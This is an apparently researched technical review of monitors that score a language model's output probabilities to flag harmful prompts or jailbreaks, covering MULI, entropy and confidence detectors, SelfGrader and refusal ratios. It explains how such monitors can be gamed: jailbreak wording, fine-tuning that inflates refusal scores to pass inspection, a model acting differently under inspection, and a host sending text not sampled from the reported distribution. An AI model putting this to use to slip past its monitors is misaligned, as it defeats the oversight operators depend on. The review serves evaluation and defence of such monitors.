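# Can monitors that read a language model's output probabilities be gamed?

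## How a monitor reads output probabilities, and what it means to game one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. Companies that run these models usually add safety monitors, which flag requests or answers as harmful so that a person or another program can step in. Most monitors read text, and some also read the probabilities the model gave to everything it could have written, which the user never sees. For example, a model may answer a dangerous request after giving a 40 per cent chance to an apology, and that probability is evidence that the request was harmful.

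A distribution-level monitor computes its score from these probabilities, not only from the finished text. Such monitors need little extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. It is less clear how far to trust them, because the probabilities could look safe even when the output is harmful. A user might find a wording that keeps the warning signs low, someone might retrain the model to make its probabilities look reassuring, or ordinary safety training might do the same by accident.

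### From scores to words

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. For the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide generation into two steps, computing the probabilities and drawing a token from them. The first step is

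pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here", with logits 3, 2 and 1:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 3 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Sure | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Here | 1 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

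Changing the temperature T changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1.

In the second step, a procedure called the sampler picks the actual token. One common sampler lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. At T = 1, "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.665 and "Sure" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 yields "Sure". The user sees a willing first word, although the probabilities available to a distribution-level monitor show that "Sorry" was more likely.

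The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. If "Sure" has probability 0.245, a comma after it 0.8, and "here" after both 0.5, the three-token opening has probability 0.245 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.098. Programmers mostly use the natural logarithms of these probabilities, because they can then add instead of multiplying. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* is one guide to these logarithms. The output distribution is the full set of probabilities for every possible next token and, through them, for every possible continuation.

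The most important sum over that set is the prompt's harmful probability mass, which is the total probability of all continuations, up to a given length, that a judge would call harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* and point out that a prompt can have a lot of it even when the sampled response is a refusal. In the toy example, a sampler that always takes the top token apologises every time, yet a third of the probability lies on openings that are not apologies. Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token openings. Every practical monitor therefore reads only a small part of the output distribution, and the first token's distribution takes the least compute to read.

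### Text, probabilities, activations

A monitor can read the text (the prompt, the answer, or both), the output distribution, or the model's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way from prompt to logits, and a monitor usually reads them with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose.

The model computes its logits from its last activations, and the sampler reduces the logits to a single token, so each stage gives a monitor a narrower view than the one before it. Monitors that read an earlier stage can also act sooner. A monitor that waits for the whole answer either delays it or raises the alarm after the user has read it, whereas the first-token probabilities are available before the first word appears. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes activation monitors that finish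 before the reply begins and add almost nothing to the running cost. The paper also cites evidence that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a monitor at the output can detect the decision well but the harmfulness only indirectly.

Access to the three is very uneven. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a scale from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the inner workings, including sampling probabilities and activations. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour) and the ability to retrain them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses similar labels and gives a typical holder for each: the model's owner has white-box access, a company that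 deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator called in after an incident has black-box access. But in that paper, grey-box access covers logs, prompts and tool records, and no model internals. A deploying company gets probabilities only if the vendor chooses to return them.

Vendors increasingly limit or withhold output probabilities. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces offers log probabilities for at most the twenty most likely tokens at each position, and support varies by model, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature had stopped working, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest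 Gemini models*, the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. So for many of the newest closed models, only the company running the model can operate a distribution-level monitor, although anyone can run one on an open-weight model, whose files are free to download. Where the top-twenty list is still available, a monitor that relies on it would miss a refusal token ranked twenty-fifth, even if that token ranks far higher than it would for a harmless prompt.

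### Refusals, thresholds and false alarms

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the refusals are formulaic. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. On the harmful set, the token "I", as in "I cannot assist with that request", had an average probability of 0.95. On the harmless set, the leading token, "Here", averaged only 0.26.

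That regularity makes a refusal opening, the first few words of a response when they take the form of a refusal, easy to see coming. Sum the probabilities of all the first tokens that usually begin one, and the result is the refusal-token probability:

R(x) = Σ p(t | x), over all refusal tokens t

for a prompt x. In the toy vocabulary, where "Sorry" is the only such token, R is 0.665. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, used this sum as a stepping stone to a detector of harmful prompts. Burdisso and colleagues put the probability P of their single token on a log-odds scale, ln(P / (1 − P)), which spreads out the extremes. A rise from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred hardly shows on a plot of probabilities. In log-odds it is a move from −9.2 to −4.6.

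Training a model to refuse certain requests does not always work. A jailbreak, a prompt written to draw out behaviour the model would otherwise refuse, can get around this training. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can weaken or remove the safeguards. Monitors exist partly for these cases.

A monitor produces a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Because harmful prompts are rare, whether a monitor is usable tends to depend mainly on its false positive rate. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of those at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of 100,000 prompts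 it flags 80 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Hu and colleagues regard a false positive rate of 5 per cent as unacceptable for a public service and argue for measuring detection at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

### One number, two opposite uses

Hu and colleagues use the refusal-token probability to detect harmful prompts. A well-trained model tends to refuse harmful requests, so a higher probability is stronger evidence that the request is harmful, whatever the model goes on to write. A user who wants to get a harmful request past the monitor therefore needs this probability to be low.

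An inspector can also use the score for reassurance about a model, by giving it requests known to be harmful and checking that it still leans towards refusing them. Burdisso and colleagues use their score in a similar way, as a proxy for whether a model is refusing. In this use, a higher score makes the model less suspect, so someone who has removed a model's safeguards and wants it to pass inspection needs the score to be high.

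A claim that refusal probability "resists manipulation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the manipulation raises or lowers the probability. A change to the weights that raises the refusal-token probability on every prompt would pass the inspection but ruin the alarm. Harmless prompts would also score high, so the operator would have to accept many false alarms or raise the threshold until the alarm caught little. The two uses can also support each other, because the probability on a given prompt cannot be both low enough to avoid triggering the alarm and high enough to satisfy the inspector. To beat both, an evader needs either a model that behaves differently under inspection or an inspector whose questions differ from those users ask, as they usually do.

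### What counts as gaming

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem earlier in people who adjust their behaviour to suit a scoring rule. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement using three quantities: the features X that the rule uses, the prediction Ŷ that it makes from them, and the target Y that the prediction is meant to track. A response to the rule is improvement if it changes Y for the better, and gaming if it changes Ŷ but not Y. For example, a student who studies for an exam improves, while one who memorises leaked answers games it, though both may get the same marks.

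For a distribution-level monitor, X is the part of the output distribution that it reads, Ŷ is its score, and Y is what the score stands for. For the alarm, Y is whether the request is harmful, and for the reassurance, it is whether the model would produce harm. Gaming is any optimisation, deliberate or not, that makes Ŷ look safer without improving Y. A safer-looking score is lower for the alarm and higher for the reassurance.

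Pure gaming and pure improvement are probably both uncommon. Classical work on strategic classification assumed that manipulation leaves the true label unchanged, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows gaming and real improvement to occur together. Safety training seems to produce such a mixture. It may reduce the probability of harmful outputs somewhat while greatly raising the probability of refusal tokens. The gaming is the part of the rise in refusal probability that is not warranted by the drop in harmful probability.

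Two other kinds of failure produce the same low scores as gaming, but neither involves selection for a low score. An ordinary error is a harmful case that scores low because the monitor is imperfect. A data shift is a change in the mix of prompts for unrelated reasons, such as a service opening in a new country where users write in a language that the monitor's builders never tested. Ordinary errors occur at a roughly steady rate when the mix of prompts is stable, and fresh data can repair the damage from a shift. By contrast, gaming concentrates on the monitor's weak spots, and fixing those may only start a search for others.

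### Who can move the reading

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, of which capabilities matter most here. Vassilev, in slides hosted by NIST, lists them as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access. For a distribution-level monitor, the relevant capabilities belong to three parties.

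A user controls the prompt but can't change the model's weights, so the mapping from prompts to probabilities is fixed. The user can only search for a prompt that makes a harmful request and still gets a low reading from the monitor.

Whoever trains the model controls the weights that map prompts to output probabilities, and so can in principle give a chosen set of prompts any first-token probabilities. A monitor that relies on the output distribution is then relying on numbers chosen by the party under suspicion.

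The host runs the model on its servers and controls the sampler, so it can leave the output probabilities unchanged and still send the user text that wasn't sampled from them. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over such a server, and they note that a compromised server can return manipulated outputs.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. A person who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it at home fills all three. Hosts also let users control parts of the sampler. OpenAI, for example, lets users of some models set the temperature, restrict sampling to the most likely tokens and add a bias to chosen logits before sampling. A monitor that reads the distribution after these adjustments measures the user's settings as well as the model, so reading the logits before the adjustments works better.

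### Gaming without intentions, and some hard cases

A model can game a monitor without intending to, because the definition above depends on what training optimises, not on intent. Training adjusts weights towards whatever scores well. If refusal openings score well, training makes them more probable, and it may do so without much effect on what the model would write after a different first word. Researchers call this shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes the output distribution mainly at the first few tokens. The monitor's reading then improves more than the model's safety does, even though nobody wanted to fool the monitor. A definition that required intent would exclude this case and leave inspectors arguing about the model's motives when the useful evidence is in the measurements.

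Dropping intent from the definition makes the boundary of gaming harder to find in some cases, such as when a user asks for something harmful in mild, roundabout language. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness while holding the intent fixed. Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-IT complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. If a monitor misses an indirect request, that is ordinary error when the user simply talks that way, but gaming when the user tried several wordings and kept the one that worked, even if they had never heard of the monitor and only wanted an answer. The prompt can be the same in both cases, so a monitor would need more than that prompt to tell them apart, and a record of earlier attempts might be enough.

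A second case concerns refusals that are real but indiscriminate. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested how short openings change the behaviour of a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. An opening made of "I" and "sorry" led the model to refuse unsafe and safe requests alike, including a harmless question about stopping a Python process. If somebody trained a model to start that way every time, its refusal reading would rise, but whether that counts as gaming depends on what the reading is meant to show. If it is meant to show that the model will not hand over harmful material, much of the improvement may be real, since a refusal hands over nothing. The reading is gamed if it is meant to show that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because that ability has not improved. It is therefore reasonable to require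 anyone who deploys a monitor to write down what its reading is for.

The dishonest host also fits the definition of gaming, though it is the most awkward of the three cases because the output distribution is unchanged and the reading has not literally improved. The host could have changed the weights to produce the same harmful text, but that would have shown up in the probabilities. Going around the sampler does not, and choosing a route because it keeps the reading clean is optimisation over the reading. This case needs a different remedy, though. The monitor's score was correct about the distribution, so a better score would not have helped. The monitor lacked a check that the text came from that distribution.

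### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of prompts and report an average. This average estimates how often the monitor will be right on similar prompts, but an opponent will supply different ones.

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of a large set of harmful prompts. Someone who draws prompts at random from the set has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ probability of getting at least one past the monitor in n tries, which is 63 per cent after a hundred tries and 95 per cent after three hundred. A host can make this much harder by suspending accounts after a few alarms. Real opponents learn from each attempt instead of drawing at random, and they can reuse and share a prompt that works. The monitor's true positive rate on that prompt is zero, even though its average over the whole set is 99 per cent.

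Kapoor and colleagues make this distinction when they measure models. For a single prompt, they estimate the harmful probability mass. For an attacker, they take the highest estimate across all the prompts the attacker has tried, which cannot fall as the attacker tries more. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On the original requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an estimated harmful mass of 0.004 and Mistral-7B-Instruct had 0.211, so Qwen looked about fifty times safer. On the worst of eighteen standard jailbreak templates, the figures were 0.907 for Qwen and 0.782 for Mistral.

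An average can mislead even when no one is trying to game the monitor. Karne set seven monitors to a false positive rate of 1 per cent on 10,000 harmless prompts, then scored them separately on the requests that Gemma refused and the ones it answered. A probe on Gemma's own activations had an AUROC, a common summary statistic, of 0.92 on the indirect requests, meaning that a randomly chosen indirect request had a 92 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. At the working threshold, however, the same probe caught 71 per cent of the indirect requests that Gemma refused anyway and only 22 per cent of those it answered. Text monitors had the same weakness to varying degrees, catching between 4 and 55 per cent of the answered requests. Combining the monitors did not help. Of 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly and answered when they were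 worded more softly, the best single monitor missed 153, and all seven together, held to the same false positive rate, missed 184.

None of the seven reads the output probabilities of the model it protects. The finding still applies to refusal-token probability, perhaps more strongly, because a model that is about to answer has already placed much of its probability on something other than a refusal. A monitor that uses refusal-token probability has to rely on whatever remains, which is likely to be lowest on these prompts.

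Testing whether a monitor can be gamed requires an adaptive evaluation, in which the opponent knows how the monitor works and optimises against it. Hu and colleagues say they did not test their detector against adversarial attacks, or on a model that a malicious user had fine-tuned to remove its safety training. Their scores measure how well the detector works on ordinary traffic through a model with its safety training intact. Against a user with time to experiment, or a trainer with access to the weights, those scores are at best an upper limit on what the monitor will catch.

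## Monitors built on the probability of a refusal

Hu and colleagues called their detector of harmful prompts MULI, short for Moderation Using LLM Introspection. They arrived at it through two simpler scores, which help explain where the signal comes from and why the obvious way of measuring it fails. Later detectors also read only the first token or first few tokens, but most measure something other than refusal.

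### From a hundred answers to one token

The direct way to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing is to ask it many times. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each prompt x from Meta's Llama 2 and counted the ones that began with a refusal phrase:

PoR(x) = (1/100) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ is a refusal]

PoR stands for probability of refusal, rᵢ is the i-th response, and the bracket equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. With the best threshold, the score correctly classified 80.5 per cent of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, labelled for toxicity. But with at most one false alarm allowed among the harmless prompts, it caught none of the harmful ones, probably because Llama 2 refuses a few harmless prompts nearly every time. The estimated PoR for those prompts is exactly 1.0, the same as for the most harmful prompts,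 so no threshold can separate them. Generating a hundred responses per prompt would also take far too much computation for a live service.

The second score is the refusal-token probability, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling, so it has no sampling error. Hu and colleagues tested three tokens one at a time, using logits because these worked better than probabilities:

| Score | Accuracy | Caught at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
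|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoR, 100 responses | 80.5% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% | 5% |
| "Cannot" | 75.5% | 45% | 13% | 10% |
| "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% | 24% |

These figures are rough, because with only 100 harmless prompts the last column allows no false alarms. The single token still scores better at the low false positive rates that matter.

The first token is an imperfect proxy for a refusal. With "Sorry" as the only refusal token, the two scores gave the same result on 86 per cent of the 200 prompts. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the first token as a proxy, and checks it by comparing the first word of the model's responses to harmful requests with the first word of its responses to jailbreak versions of them. The word was the same in about 10 per cent of cases, so it could not distinguish refusing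 from complying. The paper calls this a limitation and suggests using several opening tokens.

### Letting a regression choose the tokens

A hand-picked list of refusal tokens ignores the rest of the vocabulary. MULI uses the logits l(x) of every possible first token. It turns them into probabilities p, puts each probability on the log-odds scale, and takes a weighted sum:

f(l) = Norm(ln p − ln(1 − p)), where p = softmax(l)

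S(x) = w · f(l(x)) + b

Norm rescales each token's log-odds using the mean and spread measured on the training prompts. The vector w holds one weight per token, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

Σ BCE(sigmoid(S(x)), y) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The sigmoid squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the result moves away from y. The second term charges for every unit of weight, with λ setting the price, and drives most weights to almost nothing. Statisticians call this sparse logistic regression.

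Hu and colleagues trained MULI on 4,698 harmless and 384 harmful ToxicChat prompts and tested it on another 4,721 harmless and 362 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, MULI caught 42.54 per cent of the harmful prompts (154). LlamaGuard, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, caught 5.25 per cent (19), and OpenAI's moderation service caught 6.08 per cent (22). A rate of 0.1 per cent allows only four false alarms in this test set, so each detector's threshold depends on the scores of a few unusual harmless prompts. The gap between MULI and the other two is probably too large to be due to those few prompts, but the exact percentages could easily differ on another sample.

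MULI's lead over OpenAI's service was much smaller on a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, where MULI caught 66.85 per cent of the harmful prompts and OpenAI's service caught 63.74. Hu and colleagues attribute this to that collection having fewer ambiguous prompts. A MULI detector trained on ToxicChat caught only 31.31 per cent of the harmful prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, less than half as many as the detector trained on that collection. An operator would therefore want labelled examples from its own traffic, though perhaps not many. A version trained on nine harmless prompts and one harmful one caught 13.81 per cent of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, more than twice as many as LlamaGuard.

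The learned weights do not match the list of refusal words that a person would write. In the fully trained ToxicChat detector, "Unable" and "Cannot" have weights among the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary, but "Sorry" has a weight close to zero, so a change in its probability alone would barely move the score. One possible reason is that the probabilities of several refusal tokens rise together, and the penalty on weights encourages the regression to keep only some of them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the detector works partly by picking up the model's tendency to refuse. Calling MULI a refusal monitor is therefore a simplification, since it may also use other signals.

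### A signal too faint to sample

Hu and colleagues also trained the detector on other versions of the same numbers. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it caught 42.54 per cent of harmful prompts with either log-odds or plain log probabilities, and 45.03 per cent with logits. With raw probabilities, it caught 0.28 per cent, or one prompt out of 362. Its best accuracy with raw probabilities was 92.88 per cent, the same as a detector that never raised an alarm would score on this test set.

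The choice between raw probabilities and log-odds matters only when the detector adds values from several tokens, because converting a single token's probability to log-odds keeps the prompts in the same order. Suppose "Cannot" has a probability of one in a million on a harmless prompt and one in ten thousand on a harmful one, while the probability of "Here" varies between 0.3 and 0.6 for reasons unrelated to harm. In raw probabilities, the variation in "Here" is about 3,000 times larger than the informative change in "Cannot" and hides it. In log-odds, "Cannot" changes by 4.6 and "Here" by only 1.25.

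Much of the signal therefore lies in tokens that the model almost never writes. A person reading transcripts would not notice a token with a probability of one in ten thousand, and a score based on 100 responses would not reflect it. Log-odds and log probabilities differ noticeably only for large probabilities, so the tie between them also indicates that large probabilities contribute little.

The version that uses raw probabilities fails partly because of their scale. A rare token's raw probability would need an enormous weight to affect the sum, and the training penalty discourages weights that large. The ablation shows that a detector has to magnify small probabilities to use the information in them. The raw probabilities still contain that information, since the logarithms can be computed from them.

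A signal this faint may also be easy to damage. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In Hu and colleagues' comparison across models, it cut MULI's true positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives from 43.92 to 18.23 per cent on the smaller Llama 2 model, and from 46.13 to 24.03 per cent on the larger one. The monitor lost about half of its detections, although nobody had aimed the change at it. Hu and colleagues built a detector for each model, so outdated detector weights don't explain the drop. Rounding the model's weights probably distorted the small probabilities.

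The detector also tended to work better when built on a model that was more resistant to misuse. Hu and colleagues measured this resistance with a security score, which is 100 per cent minus the success rate of human-written jailbreaks in a standard test called HarmBench. The models differed in size, age and training method too, so the correlation does not show that safety training is the cause, but it would be expected if the signal is a suppressed refusal. It would also fit with shallow alignment, because safety training would then have its largest effect at the position MULI reads.

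Hu and colleagues expect MULI to work poorly on weakly aligned models, which most need a monitor. They suggest that the operator may have to run MULI on a separate model if a malicious user has fine-tuned the safeguards away or is launching adversarial attacks. That would give up MULI's main advantage, which is that it adds almost no computation.

### What the detection rate means in service

Harmful prompts made up 7 per cent of the ToxicChat test set. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, MULI raised 154 correct alarms and about four false ones. A public service would probably receive a much smaller share of harmful prompts.

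If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, a million prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. MULI catches 42.54 per cent of the first group, about 425 prompts, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the second, which is 999. Of 1,424 alarms, about 30 per cent are right. LlamaGuard would produce the same 999 false alarms while catching about 50 harmful prompts, so only 5 per cent of its alarms would be right. Moving MULI's threshold changes the balance:

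| False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 812 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 425 | 999 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 240 | 100 | 71% |

The low false-alarm rate in the last row is weakly supported. The test used 4,721 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.01 per cent means that none of them triggered an alarm. A true rate of 0.06 per cent could easily produce the same result, and the service would then have about 600 false alarms instead of 100.

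Whether 30 per cent precision is good enough depends on what the operator does with flagged prompts. The operator could easily send all 1,424 to a slower, more careful classifier. Blocking them would turn away 999 harmless requests and still let 575 harmful ones through.

### Refusal against compliance in diffusion models

The score most similar to the refusal-token sum is one for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add up the probability of 36 refusal tokens across all the blank positions and divide it by the probability of 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here". They compute this ratio before the model fills in any position.

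On three models, the ratio separated direct harmful requests from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of tokens mattered more than their number. Five well-chosen tokens were enough, while a list of synonyms that left out the words the model most often used to refuse did noticeably worse. The English lists did not work well on Chinese prompts, but new lists that Bach and colleagues derived did.

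Two published families of jailbreak template brought the AUROC down to between 0.15 and 0.49, where guessing would give 0.5. At 0.15, a harmless prompt looks more suspicious than an attack 85 per cent of the time. These templates were already in circulation when Bach and colleagues tested the ratio, so an attack can make a prompt look safer on a refusal score even if nobody designed it to do so. To detect such attacks, Bach and colleagues add two measures that track the model as it fills in the response, which belong with monitors of the whole response.

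### Hesitation as a warning sign

Other detectors ignore which tokens are likely and measure how widely the model's probability is spread among them. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a harmless prompt usually leaves one or two likely first tokens, while a jailbreak leaves more and so raises the entropy, a measure of this spread. The paper's classifier takes the fifty highest log probabilities at each of the first five positions, but not the tokens they belong to, so it cannot directly detect whether the most likely token is part of an apology.

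Free Jailbreak Detection reduces the idea to one number. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, put a short encouraging instruction a, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt x and read the probability of the most likely first token:

C(x) = maxᵢ softmax(l(a + x) / τ)ᵢ

where τ is a temperature that they tune on training data. The detector flags the prompt if C falls below a threshold. The instruction tends to make the model more confident on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks, apparently because a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from it.

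The temperature is there because some models put almost all the probability on one token for every prompt. Changing it never alters the ranking of tokens within a prompt, but it can alter how prompts rank by the probability of their top token. Chen and colleagues compare a prompt with logits 10, 9 and 1 to one with logits 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first prompt now ranks higher.

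If a model is certain to decline a blunt request for something dangerous, MULI's score should be high, but Free Jailbreak Detection, which measures the model's confidence, would not flag the request. That is acceptable for a jailbreak detector, since the refusal already deals with the request. However, an operator cannot use the two scores interchangeably.

Chen and colleagues measured performance by area under the curve (AUC), the same statistic as AUROC. Against AutoDAN, a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks, their detector scored 0.96 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.80 on a Vicuna model of the same size. On the larger Vicuna model, it scored 0.94 with the encouraging instruction and 0.05 without it. Without the instruction, AutoDAN's prompts made that model more confident than harmless prompts did, even though AutoDAN is designed to obtain an answer and not to fool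 a confidence monitor. The signal evidently depends on the model and the wording, and Chen and colleagues say their method does not perform consistently well across all models.

The entropy-based detector SENTRY extends the reading to ten tokens. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, compute

TokenSAR = Σᵢ Rᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token the model wrote, given everything before it, and Rᵢ is the token's share of the meaning. They estimate that share by deleting the token and measuring how much the sentence changes. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 times its share, and one with a probability of 0.3 adds 1.20 times its share, so the score is high when the model was unsure about words that matter.

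On Llama 3 8B, the typical score was 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for jailbreaks. Plainly harmful prompts score low because the model gives its standard refusal a high probability. SENTRY's F1, a combined measure of how many attacks it catches and how many of its alarms are right, was 0.84, against 0.63 for a small version of Llama Guard. The comparison somewhat favours SENTRY, because Llama Guard had only the first ten tokens of each answer to judge. Like MULI, SENTRY needs a well-aligned model. On Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, jailbreaks scored no higher than harmless prompts, and SENTRY's F1 fell to 0.45, against 0.88 for Llama Guard.

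Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to a live service. For most models, Rubenbauer and colleagues used a single combination of jailbreak techniques on all fifty harmful requests, so the high scores may partly reflect that combination. They also set the threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless prompts, which they describe as cautious, so about a quarter of harmless prompts exceed it. With the traffic from the earlier example, this threshold would produce around 250,000 false alarms per million prompts and catch at most 1,000 harmful ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer attacks.

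### Asking the model for a grade

SelfGrader gets its probabilities by asking the model a separate question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, insert the user's request into a prompt that asks how malicious it is on a numerical scale, and read the probabilities of the number tokens without letting the model settle on one. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is. With Q numbers from 0 to Q − 1, the score is

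s⁺ = Σ v × p⁺(v), s⁻ = Σ v × p⁻(v)

s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (Q − 1 − s⁻)

where v runs over the numbers, and p⁺ and p⁻ are their probabilities under the two questions. On a scale from 0 to 9, a request with an average maliciousness of 7 and an average harmlessness of 3 scores ½ × 7 + ½ × 6 = 6.5. That is above the midpoint of 4.5, so SelfGrader blocks it.

On Llama 3 8B, across six kinds of attack, SelfGrader reduced the share of attempts that produced harmful output from 9.98 to 1.32 per cent. On average, about 13 per cent of attack prompts still got past it, though the model itself refused many of these. For a set of harmful requests in Bengali, 52 per cent got past. On harmless prompts, the false positive rate averaged 1.92 per cent and reached 6.3 per cent on a set of innocent requests that look harmful. Hu and colleagues compared detectors at a much lower false positive rate, 0.1 per cent, so the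 results do not show whether SelfGrader or their method is better.

The results also vary widely with the model and the wording of the questions. On two Qwen models from Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues report that no attack got through and that SelfGrader blocked no harmless prompts. On Vicuna, 55 per cent of one set of human-written jailbreaks got through. Removing the sample grades from the prompts on Llama 3 raised the share of attacks that passed from 13 to 70 per cent, and removing the question about harmlessness raised false positives to 29 per cent. SelfGrader took 0.78 seconds per request on Llama 3, nearly as long as the 0.86 seconds the model took to answer.

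### Which detectors faced an informed opponent

All of these detectors performed well on at least some jailbreaks that already existed. Only one of the five also went through a full adaptive evaluation:

| Detector | Adaptive evaluation | What its developers say |
|---|---|---|
| MULI | None | Not tested against adversarial attacks or malicious fine-tuning |
| Free Jailbreak Detection | Yes, on one model | An attacker with full knowledge can break it to some degree |
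| SelfGrader | Partial: attacks that adjust to responses | Robust to adaptive attacks |
| SENTRY | None | Assumes that attackers do not optimise against entropy |
| Refusal-to-compliance ratio | Partial: variations on known attacks | Full optimisation left to future work |

Chen and colleagues ran their test on the smaller Vicuna model. The detector's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.86 against ordinary attacks, but fell to 0.48 against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. At that level, it distinguished attacks from harmless prompts about as well as guessing would. The AUC does not measure how often the evasive prompts still drew out a harmful answer, which is the attacker's ultimate goal.

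When Chen and colleagues prepared the attack on a different model and transferred it to Vicuna, the AUC was about 0.9, higher than for ordinary attacks. They conclude that the detection method remains effective in practice and suggest hiding it from attackers. This defence is reasonable for a company that keeps its model private, but weaker for a service built on an open-weight model, because an attacker can practise on an identical copy and only the detector's settings remain secret.

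Zhang and colleagues describe three of their attacks as adaptive. These attacks generate prompts and revise them based on the results. Together they succeeded 51 per cent of the time against the unprotected Llama 3 and 2.67 per cent against SelfGrader, which is good evidence that SelfGrader resists a persistent user who sees only text. However, Zhang and colleagues say in their appendix that such attacks take account of the defence only "in some cases", and they describe no attack that directly minimises the grade. Their test is closer to trial and error than to Chen and colleagues' test.

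Bach and colleagues varied the strength and timing of known attacks on two diffusion models. Every variation that evaded their three combined measures failed to produce harmful content. They also give a mathematical argument that it should be hard for an attack to both evade the measures and succeed. They do not claim to have settled the question, and they say that a test against an attack deliberately optimised to evade the measures would most strengthen their work.

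Rubenbauer and colleagues warn that attackers who understand SENTRY could write prompts that keep the model's uncertainty low, and that an operator might then have to combine SENTRY with other signals.

The only full adaptive test was therefore on a confidence score. None of these groups ran one on refusal-token probability or on MULI, so there is no measurement of how far an informed attacker could lower either. Still, there is little reason to expect them to be safer. Like the confidence score, both are simple functions of the first token's logits, and an attacker with the model's weights can calculate how changing the prompt would move them.

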